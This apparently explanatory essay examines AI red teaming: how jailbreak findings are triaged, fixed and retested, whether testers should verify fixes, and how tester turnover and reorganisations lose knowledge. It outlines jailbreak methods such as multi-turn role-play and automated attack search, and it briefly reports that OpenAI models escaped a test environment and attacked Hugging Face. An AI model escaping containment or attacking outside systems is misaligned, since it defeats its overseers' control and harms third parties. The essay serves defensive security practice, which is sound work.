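# Staffing continuity in AI red teams, and whether testers should verify fixes to their own findings

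## From a reported flaw to a verified fix: the steps and the people

AI red teaming means attacking an AI model or product to find its flaws. The red team may consist of people or automated systems. When it finds a flaw, the developer changes the model or the software around it, and someone then has to decide whether the flaw is gone. This raises two staffing questions, which are whether a developer should keep the same testers from one release to the next and whether the tester who found a flaw should also judge its fix.

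Neither question is easy to settle, because the same experience both helps and hinders a tester. The tester who found a flaw knows which attempts worked, which nearly worked and which she didn't get round to trying. But she also has a settled idea of what the flaw is, and when she checks the fix she will tend to look where she looked before. A newcomer doesn't have that habit but has to learn about the flaw from someone else's notes.

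### A borrowed term

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified computer systems. The term then passed from computer security to AI.

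The term "red teaming" became less precise when it was applied to AI. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises along with the research literature and found no agreement on what the activity is for, what it should test or who should do it. Some teams consisted of handpicked experts, some of crowdworkers and some of language models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that red teaming measures security but does not improve it. Any improvement has to come from what the developer does afterwards.

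### One finding, from discovery to the next release

Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track the issues that red teams raise, rank them by risk, fix them, and check that the fixes cause no new problems. Without these steps, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". An invented example shows who does each step.

Suppose an outside firm is attacking a developer's new chat assistant before release. The assistant refuses to write a scam letter when asked outright, but Mara, one of the firm's testers, discovers that it will write one if she works up to the request over several turns of role-play. She has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, which makes her the finder.

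Mara's observation becomes a finding when she reports it with the evidence someone else needs to reproduce it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They concluded that developers need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location to repair a flaw. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. If Mara's report doesn't say that she used the assistant through its website, the person who later retests it may go through the programming interface and unknowingly attack a different system.

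The next step is triage, in which the developer decides whether the report describes a flaw, how serious it is and how soon to fix it. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy, and people can disagree about what an implicit policy forbids. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that developers contest severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests, and received only an automated reply. Both men work on finding jailbreaks, so this is the finders' perspective. At least one developer, Anthropic, agrees with them in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the industry has no consensus on how to describe a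 jailbreak's severity, and it has since published a draft scale for comment.

If the developer accepts Mara's finding, its engineers build a fix, meaning any change intended to remove the flaw. They might retrain the model on examples of the role-play, or add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or outputs and blocks harmful ones. The fix could also be a change to the product or a rule that the developer bans accounts that produce scam letters. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), in computer security the red team demonstrates the flaw and makes a fair case for its seriousness, and the organisation that owns the system works with the red team to develop the remedy. Mara may therefore have advised on the fix before anyone asks her to test it.

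Verification, or the retest, checks whether the fix works. The easiest form is a replay, in which someone sends Mara's original conversation again, unchanged. If the assistant now refuses, the developer knows only that the fix works on that conversation. The assistant may still fail on a variant, a different attack that exploits the same underlying weakness, such as another kind of story or another language. Software security keeps one catalogue for types of weakness and another for individual vulnerabilities, and Sinha and colleagues recommend the same separation for AI flaws that have no complete fix. A replay tests one individual vulnerability, so the developer needs variants to test for the type of weakness behind it. Mara could do this work, or the engineers who built the fix, or an independent checker, meaning someone who neither found the flaw nor built the fix.

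Someone with authority over the release then closes the finding or holds the model back. Retests seldom show zero failures, so closing a finding usually means accepting that some remain. *ARES* (2026) describes a research system that attacks a model and then repairs it. The system's discovery rate for vulnerabilities was 63.5% on the original model and 4.3% in a second round after the repair. The remaining failures often involved ambiguous requests, where people could disagree about what counts as harm. The researchers argue that training these failures away would typically make the model refuse harmless requests too.

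After closure, the developer can add Mara's conversation to its regression suite, a stored set of past attacks that it runs on every new version. A regression is a fixed flaw that returns in a later version, and Mara may be working for somebody else by the time one appears.

Most such cycles happen in private, but one in June 2026 was largely public. Within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on its cybersecurity abilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also mentions researchers at several other companies. The parties could not agree on triage. Anthropic argued that the technique exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the government's report, called it "the model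 working as intended" in an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. The Commerce Department still imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users, which in effect made the government the release decision-maker.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30. The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it is closer to a replay result than to a test of variants. Anthropic does not say whether the Amazon researchers, who knew the technique best, tried to break the fix.

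### Why a fixed model is not like patched software

A programmer who fixes an ordinary bug usually changes a few lines of code and can read them afterwards. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with AI, where many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. They grant that some software problems are also hard to fix, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it is large enough to change what a retest can establish.

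A model may answer the same request differently from one run to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the output. Each answer was labelled a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance, and 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, changed label at least once. Even at temperature zero, which should remove chance, 5% to 12% changed, though inconsistent labelling by the model that classified the answers caused part of this. Larsen used no jailbreaks, and a large commercial model might be steadier. Still, a single refusal on replay may be luck, and how many times to replay Mara's conversation is a statistical question.

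Retraining also changes more than its target, because it adjusts numbers that the model uses for everything it does, not only for scam letters. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared models' free-form answers before and after a change. A language model proposed descriptions of the differences, and the researchers kept only those that held up on new prompts. They tested 135 categories of statement about personality and behaviour, and confirmed differences in about 108 after a broad change, in which a model learned from another model's reasoning. After knowledge editing, a far narrower change, they still confirmed differences in about 41. Those differences were faint, and a judge could tell the two models apart only somewhat better than chance, but a retest confined to the edited facts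 would have missed them. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) likewise warns that mitigations may introduce new risks. A full check of Mara's assistant would therefore have to test whether it now turns away novelists as well as fraudsters.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) notes that vendors typically ship major versions once or twice a year, and proposes a patch as a lighter fix for the months between. The patch is a short block of trained numbers that the vendor places in front of the user's input, leaving the model itself unchanged. For one Llama-2 model, it was 0.003% of the model's size. In experiments on toxicity and gender bias, the patched models came close to safer reference models. But the patch acts on harmless inputs as well as harmful ones, so it is not local in the way a corrected line of code is.

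Models differ most from software at the next release, because the developer may train the new model from scratch. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four commercial models, and later their successors, with the same 726 attack prompts written by 26 professional red teamers. Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, and more often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on its predecessor, while Mistral's Pixtral improved. The paper's overall changes do not match its rates for individual models, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

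A regression can also appear in one version and disappear in a later one. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracks the gap between code that works and code that is also secure. With 50 attempts per task, that gap widened in the middle generation of models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, then narrowed again by the newest. Anyone who compared only the oldest and newest versions would have seen progress and missed the regression in between.

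The clearest warning about replays comes from Mitra (2026), *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. Mitra used an automated search to evolve attacks against four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed each collection on the other generations. Only 4.5% to 6.7% of the attacks evolved on other generations drew harmful answers from Gemma 3. But when the search was run on Gemma 3 itself, 33.7% of the resulting attacks succeeded, the highest rate of the four generations and well above the 19.0% for Gemma 2. A developer who relied on replays would have mistaken the weakest model in the family for a fairly safe one. Mitra had only three runs per model, calls the ordering directional, and used a small language model as the judge. Even so, the gap between 6.7% and 33.7% is hard to attribute to noise. If Mara's old conversation fails on next year's assistant, the fix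 may have survived, or the new model may be vulnerable to different attacks.

### Building, finding and verifying

Finding a flaw, building a fix and verifying the fix are separate jobs, and even careful guidance can leave one of them unassigned. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for organisers of red-teaming exercises covers who will implement a mitigation and how its efficacy will be evaluated, but not who should evaluate it.

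The principle that nobody should mark their own work is a sound objection to having the engineers who built the fix verify it. They have an interest in seeing it pass, and they will naturally test the cases they designed it for. The same objection is usually raised against letting Mara verify it, but she didn't work on the fix. If it fails, the failure is not hers, and a tester's reputation may even gain from breaking the system a second time.

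The objection that a tester would be marking her own work is partly right, because she would be relying on her own description of the flaw. She might report a problem with role-play when the real weakness is that the assistant loses track of a user's purpose over any long conversation. The engineers may then fix role-play, and she may confirm in good faith that they have, while the wider weakness remains. She is also less independent if she helped design the fix, which makes her partly a builder, or if her firm depends on the developer for its next contract.

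When Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models, a central red team, independent of the team that did the training, both found the flaws and tested the fixes. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a five-stage cycle: preparing safety data, training on it, running benchmarks, red teaming, and identifying the vulnerabilities to address in the next round. The red team attacked the release candidates, its reports shaped new training data, and it attacked again in later rounds. Over several rounds, the share of harmful responses to prompts the red team had used fell by 75% on average. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the staffing arrangement, because the training drew on the same red team's reports and Microsoft did not compare the result with what a fresh set of testers would have found.

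Automation can merge all three jobs back into one. The research system in *ReSI* (2026) attacks a model, passes the successful attacks to an automated search for a better training recipe, and attacks the model again in the next round. The system can accept new attack methods and new safety data, but unless someone adds them, a weakness that the existing methods cannot reach will be missing from both the training data and the next test.

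## What experienced testers know, and what is lost when they leave

Suppose the developer hires Mara's firm again a year later, when the next version of its chat assistant is nearly ready. The firm can send Mara or a colleague who is just as skilled but has never worked on the product. Either would get the written report on the role-play jailbreak, but Mara would also know a good deal that isn't in it.

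An experienced tester remembers what failed. Her report describes the attack that worked, but she may have tried forty others first, and in two of them the assistant wrote half a scam letter before it stopped. She would start with those two, because a small change in the model can turn a near miss into a success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a real case. Government testers built a system that refines attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. If they had discarded the weak version as a failure, they would have needed a different starting point.

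Mara also remembers why earlier fixes failed. Perhaps the engineers first tried a classifier that looked for phrases typical of scam letters, and she got round it in an afternoon. Their second classifier, which read the whole conversation, worked. The developer's records may mention only the second, because it shipped only that one. If someone later replaces it with a cheaper classifier that reads one message at a time, Mara will recognise the old mistake, but her colleague would have to discover it.

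Mara also knows how the safeguards fit together. A refusal may come from the model's own training, from a classifier that screens the request, or from one that screens the answer. These refusals may look much the same to a user, but each calls for a different attack, and Mara has learned to tell them apart. She knows which engineer can tell her whether an odd answer is a bug or an intended policy, and which one can get a serious finding looked at the night before a launch.

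Some of this knowledge goes out of date. Attacks on one generation of a model may fail on the next, as Mitra found with Gemma, so Mara's old prompts may be of little use if the developer trains the next assistant from scratch. Her knowledge of the safeguards should last longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safeguards around that model build on those for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who had learned how the older safeguards worked would have had a head start on the new ones.

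### What a handover can pass on

Researchers who study organisations distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they cannot easily put into words. Robillard applied this distinction to software in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, interviewing 27 developers and managers at three companies about times when they needed something only a former colleague had known.

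Most of what Mara knows about the assistant is explicit knowledge that she could write down, such as the forty failed prompts, the reason the first classifier didn't work and the names of the engineers. Her sense that a particular refusal is weak, and that one more attempt might work, is tacit knowledge she gained from reading thousands of refusals. In the model of learning that Robillard uses, one person picks up tacit knowledge directly from another, a process called socialisation. A newcomer would have to sit beside Mara while she works, so the firm would need to hire the newcomer before Mara leaves.

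Much explicit knowledge never gets written down either. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of software teams at a national space research centre, six of the ten participants said that developers often join and leave, and that knowledge of past failures goes with them. One engineer said that senior colleagues lack the time to record what they have learned. Existing records were scattered over several platforms, and people often overlooked them. Ten participants at one centre is a small sample, but any team that tests models against a launch date would recognise the time pressure they describe, and can easily put off writing up a failed attack because nobody is waiting for it.

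People may also prefer to keep what they know to themselves. A software architect told Robillard that some colleagues guard their knowledge of a product because it is "their bread and butter". An outside red-teaming firm has a stronger reason than an employee to guard its knowledge, because it sells its techniques. A developer that depends on such a firm may receive all of the firm's findings without learning how it made them.

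Testers can put some of their skill into software, which remains after they leave. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, asking a chatbot for instructions for making a biological weapon. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. A successor could run the same algorithm, but if it stopped working against a safeguard, adapting it would take someone who understood why it had worked before.

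### Repeated access for the government institutes

Anthropic has published the fullest account of testers who returned repeatedly. Its work with UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as consultation and grew over about a year into continuing access. Both tested several versions of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, before and after deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

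Anthropic gave the testers access to early versions of the classifiers and to models at every level of protection, from no safeguards to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. They also received details of the safeguards' design, a list of known vulnerabilities and the detailed content policy, and they could see the classifiers' scores for their attempts. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily.

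The testers found several weaknesses, including to attacks that hid instructions to the system inside other text and attacks that disguised harmful requests with ciphers. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single attack. Anthropic concludes that one-off evaluations have value, but that outside testers who work with a developer over a long period get to know its systems well and can find more complicated flaws.

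This judgement comes from a participant with an interest in describing the partnership as a success. Anthropic did not compare the institutes with equally capable testers who were new to its systems. The testers' access also grew alongside their experience, and Anthropic lists deep access as a separate reason for the good results. In its short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI credits access and non-public details of the safeguards, and makes no claim about continuity. Anthropic also does not say whether the same individuals took part throughout. An institute's staff can change during a long relationship with a developer, in which case some of the benefit comes from records and agreements.

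OpenAI similarly says that working with private firms over several launches lets their testers get to know its policies and safeguards and refine their attacks. Four red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The bar was high in cybersecurity, where an attack counted only if it got past the policy and left the model able to do useful offensive work.

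That result has two possible explanations. The safeguards may have been strong enough to defeat people who knew them well, or the returning testers may have been trying the kinds of attack that OpenAI had already learned to stop. OpenAI's own searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits. This could support the second explanation, but the difference may again come from access, because much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming was done with access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which the outside firms could not read.

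A developer could separate the two with a fairly simple experiment, giving returning testers and equally skilled newcomers the same access, documents and hours on the same new version, then comparing what each group found. Until someone does this, the case for continuity rests on plausible reasoning and claims by organisations that have chosen to practise it.

### Comparing one release with the next

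A stable team is also useful for measurement. If the same people attack two versions of a product in the same way, a change in the time they need to succeed is evidence about the safeguards. When the testers change between versions, the difference may only reflect who did the testing.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time its testers needed to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse requests in two leading models released six months apart. The first model took 10 minutes of expert time and the second more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tried.

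The ratio needs some care because the testers used an attack that was already public on the first model but had to invent one for the second. The 10 minutes is mostly the time it takes to use somebody else's discovery. It is a fair measure of how exposed the first model was, since a criminal could have used the same attack, but it doesn't show how long the testers would have needed to find the attack themselves. UK AISI also doesn't name the models or say whether they came from the same developer, and developers differ a great deal. Davies, who heads the institute's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. The category of request matters even more. One model took around five hours to break for biological misuse and around 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

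Such a series can easily mislead if it mixes different kinds of safeguards. In 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The New York Times reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, apparently the same test. The earlier figures of 10 minutes and seven hours are for biology, so comparing them with the six hours for hacking would show very little about whether safeguards have improved.

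Even with the same category and the same developer, a stable team's times are hard to compare from one test to the next, because its members get better. Davies calls time-to-attack "a pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks. Suppose the testers had become twice as fast between the two biology tests. Seven hours of their work would then equal 14 hours at their earlier speed, and the second model would have been about 84 times as hard to break as the first, instead of 42. If next year's model also takes seven hours, the safeguards may not have improved, or they may have improved at the same rate as the testers.

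Turnover has the opposite effect and makes safeguards look stronger than they are. If experienced testers leave and their successors take twice as long to break a safeguard, one that used to take seven hours will take 14 and appear to have doubled in strength, even though it hasn't changed. This makes the developer too confident, and it may release a model partly because its best testers have left. That error is more dangerous than the excessive pessimism that results when testers improve.

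One way round this is to test several models at the same time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models under identical conditions by how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The testers' skill is the same for all four, so it cannot explain the difference. But the comparison covers only one date, so it doesn't show whether any developer is improving.

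To measure improvement, a team could attack last year's version again alongside the new one. Returning testers would skew the results because they already know how to break the old version. Newcomers who attack the two versions in random order would give a cleaner comparison.

A fixed set of prompts also removes the effect of staff changes, but it introduces its own bias. OpenAI reports that, without its production safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of a set of attacks on high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had its attacker models write those prompts specifically to break earlier models, so it expected the earlier models to do badly. The gap shows only that the new model resists attacks designed for its predecessors.

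### How quickly a team forgets

How much a team forgets when testers leave depends on how many people knew each thing. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a red team leaves every year. Each tester then has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of still being there after two years. If only one tester knows about a flaw, the team has a 0.51 chance of losing that knowledge within two years. If two testers know about it, both have to leave, and the chance is 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26. With three testers, it is 0.13.

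If a share *r* of the team leaves each year and *n* people know about a flaw, the chance that none of them remains after *t* years is (1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*)^*n*. The first three columns of figures below use this formula with *r* = 0.3.

| People who knew of the flaw | None left after one year | None left after two years | None left after three years | None left after two years, if reorganisations can remove the whole team |
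|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If a team had found 100 flaws and two members knew about each one, it could expect that after two years both of those people would have left for 26 of the flaws. This calculation leaves out written records and handovers, which would lower the number of forgotten flaws, and forgetting by people who stay, which would raise it.

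The formula assumes that testers leave independently of one another, which is often false. Colleagues follow each other to new employers, and they react to the same management decisions. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, February 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week.

The last column keeps each tester's chance of having left after two years at 0.51, but supposes that part of it comes from a 10% chance that a reorganisation removes the whole team at once. This raises the chance that everyone has left only slightly for two people, from 0.26 to 0.29, but from 0.03 to 0.12 for five. For ten people, the chance would be about 0.001 if they left independently, but the possible reorganisation keeps it at 0.10 or higher. Telling more teammates about a flaw protects against resignations, but keeping that knowledge through a reorganisation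 requires someone outside the team who has it, or a record that outlasts the team.

### What software projects have lost

Software engineering researchers have measured this kind of loss. In the best-known attempt, from 2016, Peter Rigby and colleagues studied the Chromium web browser and a telephone system at the company Avaya. They used the history of the code to see who had last changed each line, and counted a file as abandoned when at least 90% of its lines came from people who had since left. They assumed that nobody still on the project properly understood such a file.

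In the original study of Chromium, turnover left an average of 194 newly abandoned files per quarter, and an average of 709 in the worst 5% of quarters. In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard rebuilt the method from scratch and applied it to Chromium and seven other open-source projects. They found an average of 268 for Chromium over a different period, and a worst-case average of 700. Most of the other projects also had many small losses and a few very large ones, and some of the extremes were more severe than those in the original study. Abandoned files tended to stay in the software for a long time without anyone taking them over.

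The worst-case figures are less solid than the averages. Rigby and colleagues had only 17 quarters of data for Chromium and eight for Avaya, and 5% of 17 quarters is less than one quarter. Their average of 709 therefore comes from a smooth curve fitted to the data rather than from observed quarters. Measuring knowledge by changes to files is also crude, because a developer may understand a file she has never edited or have forgotten one she wrote. In *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), a reviewer for It Will Never Work in Theory doubted that such changes capture who knows what, though he had nothing better to suggest.

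Both studies bear on the assumption of independence. The large losses in a few quarters are consistent with people sometimes leaving together, but the departure of a single prolific developer could also cause such a spike. When Rigby and colleagues simulated random departures, the results did not match the real losses, which suggested that the developers who had contributed most were less likely to leave. If red teams are similar, the most knowledgeable testers would stay longer than the 30% rate implies, and the table somewhat underestimates what they know.

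Lost knowledge seems to affect the product as well as the people who maintain it. Robillard cites Audris Mockus's earlier finding that customers were more likely to report defects after recent departures from an organisation. Robillard's own interviewees talked more about lost time. After a colleague left, they had to reverse-engineer the code to learn its purpose, or search for an explanation that somebody had probably written down.

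Red teams may be worse off than programming teams when someone leaves. A departing programmer leaves code that her successor can read, even if the reasons for it are gone. But when Mara tries an attack and it fails, the assistant doesn't change, so unless she or the software she uses keeps a log, her successor has no record of the attempt.

Software teams have at least one low-effort remedy, code review. A second developer reads a change before it goes into the product, and so learns about that part of the code. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) cites studies at Google and Microsoft in which review doubled the number of files that developers knew. It also finds that ordinary review lowers the risk from turnover, and it proposes choosing reviewers partly for what they would learn. A red team could similarly have a second tester reproduce each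 finding. In the example above, that would cut the chance of losing a flaw within two years from 0.51 to 0.26. Having somebody other than Mara check the fix would also spread knowledge of the flaw, whatever the check reveals.

### Reorganisations, and OpenAI in 2026

A reorganisation can make people's knowledge unavailable even if they stay at the company. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Frequent reorganisations were one of the three main obstacles to their work, because each one made it harder to find out what the company already knew and to maintain relationships with colleagues. These workers had little formal authority and depended on persuading product teams to act, so losing a contact could mean losing the only way to get something fixed.

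The study is limited as evidence about red teams. Its subjects did many kinds of ethics work, and the researchers approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and those who agreed may have had more to complain about. Still, a tester with a serious finding faces much the same problem as an ethics worker with an objection, because someone else has to make the change. Robillard found the same effect in software companies, where an internal transfer could lose as much knowledge as a complete departure. One developer said a team that had moved to another project was now too busy even to answer questions.

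A dispute about OpenAI in the summer of 2026 concerned this kind of change. The company's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web's article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), gives both accounts.

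At OpenAI, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas such as biological and cyber risk, and the company says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. If so, the experts still have their knowledge, but someone who wants to know how a weakness in one area affects another has to ask several teams instead of one.

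In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' explanations. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Balesni said he believed they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was part of his job.

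We can't infer much from either event about the quality of OpenAI's testing. The company published its GPT-6 Astra system card about a month after the reported reorganisation, and the card describes a large testing programme, including reruns of past jailbreaks that found no material regressions. Testing therefore continued, but the people doing it may have known less, and rerunning recorded attacks wouldn't reveal that. The dismissals came after the card, and the direct loss from them is most likely to be contacts, because Korbak dealt with an outside evaluator and Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The three also said they feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, testers who stayed might keep what they know to themselves, and counting departures wouldn't measure that loss.

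### Why testers leave

Pay is an obvious reason for testers to leave government. UK AISI has roughly 100 employees and, apart from senior leaders, pays them up to £145,000 a year. The New York Times reports that many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies, and that some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". The phrase suggests both public service and a temporary stay. An institute that recruits on those terms can attract people it couldn't otherwise afford, but it has to plan for losing them just as they have come to know the developers' systems well.

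The material testers work with can also drive them to leave. To find out whether a model will produce threats, abuse or graphic violence, testers have to ask for it repeatedly and read the output. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* advises organisations to let testers step away when they need to and to support their mental health. It is uncertain how much burnout from this work adds to turnover in red teams, but the testers who handle the worst material are probably the most likely to burn out, and few others will know that material as well. They may also leave at around the same time because they share the same strain.

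The natural remedy is to rotate people away from harmful material. This also disrupts continuity, but much less than a resignation does. Robillard distinguishes partial departures from complete ones, in which the person is no longer available. A tester who moves to milder work in the same firm no longer has to read the harmful outputs every day, and she can still tell her successor which attacks nearly worked if her new manager gives her the time.

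## Recording findings so that later teams can use them

If Mara's new manager doesn't give her that time, her successor has only her written notes, which can be enough to repeat an attack. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reuses 28 jailbreaks. Most came from experienced testers, who had reported them through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, or developed them at the British and American government institutes. The researchers applied each jailbreak as a template, so they could use it on a new request without the finder's help. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) automatically turns published descriptions of attacks into working code. The strongest rebuilt attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on as many as eight of the ten models tested.

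Unlike published papers, most bug reports are not written for strangers. A record is also much less helpful when an old attack stops working and someone has to find out why or adapt it, though how much less depends on what the record contains.

### What a reusable record contains

Software can collect part of the record automatically. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Microsoft's red team used in more than 100 operations. The tool stores every exchange with the system under test, including failed attempts that would otherwise go unrecorded. If the tester translates or encodes a request before sending it, the tool keeps both versions, so a later reader doesn't have to decipher it. Testers can export the conversations or keep them in a central database. They still have to write down why they tried something and what they concluded from the answer, because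 the log doesn't include their reasoning.

A full record of Mara's finding might look like this, with invented details:

| Part of the record | Mara's entry | Use to a later tester |
|---|---|---|
| Version and access | Third release candidate, through the website, all safeguards on | Another route may have different safeguards |
| Settings | Default temperature, English, new account | A changed setting can look like a fix |
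| Full transcript | All nine turns, with the assistant's replies | The decisive turn may not be the last |
| Success rate | 14 of 20 runs | Gives later results something to compare with |
| Rule for judging | Success means a letter that a fraudster could send as it stands | Another judge might count half a letter |
| Suspected cause | The assistant loses track of the user's purpose in long conversations; the attack also worked twice without role-play | Suggests variants |
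| Other attempts | Forty failures, two of which produced half a letter | Shows where to start next time |
| Fixes tried | Phrase classifier: rejected, bypassed in an afternoon. Whole-conversation classifier: accepted, 1 success in 20 runs | Stops someone from bringing back the first one |

Mara should mark the suspected cause as a guess and give her evidence for it. If she writes only "role-play flaw", her successor will test role-play. He can disagree with her guess if she also records that the attack worked without role-play.

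The entry on a fix should give the reasons for it as well as the outcome. *ReSI*, an automated system that attacks and retrains models, offers an example in its repair of one Qwen model. The system rejected its first full-scale repair because the model's score for following instructions fell from 98% to 92%, and the rules allowed a loss of only three points. It then continued training the rejected model by a different method. The score recovered to 96%, and the success rate of one difficult type of attack fell from 26% to 4%. An engineer who saw only the final model might later drop the second stage to save money, without knowing what it had repaired. The instruction test had just 50 prompts, so the six-point loss came from three answers, which is a good reason to record the number of trials with every percentage.

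### Building and running a regression suite

A finding can go into the regression suite once a computer can rerun it. For Mara's finding, an engineer writes a script that sends her side of the conversation turn by turn, and specifies how many times to run it and what counts as success. He then runs it on the version that had the flaw. If the result is far from the recorded 14 out of 20, something is wrong with the script, and a refusal from a later version wouldn't be evidence that the flaw was fixed. The developer has to keep the old version available for this check.

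Next, the engineer adds variants of the attack and harmless requests that resemble it, such as a novelist's request for a scene with a con artist. The harmless requests show whether a new version passes simply by refusing more requests.

When a release candidate is ready, the team runs the suite twice, once on the complete product and once on the model without its classifiers. The second run can reveal regressions in the model that a good classifier would hide. The team compares each attack's success rate with its rate on the previous version, and a person reads the transcripts wherever the rate has risen. If an attack works again, the team reopens the finding with its old record attached. After the current round of testing ends, the team adds the new findings to the suite.

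The team has to repeat this for every release, because a newer model may be easier to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three models on the two attack families that all three faced. Attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% of the time on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

A suite also becomes more expensive to run as it grows. With 300 findings, ten variants of each and 20 runs per variant, running the suite once takes 60,000 conversations, and running it twice on every release candidate takes 120,000 per candidate. Deleting attacks that have stopped working saves money, but the team may then miss them if they work on a later model. In the same study, one-shot persuasion, in which the attacker sends a single persuasive message and doesn't adapt it, succeeded only 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 but 7.63% of the time on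 Fable 5.1. A team could reasonably have dropped the attack after testing Fable 5, and would then have missed the increase.

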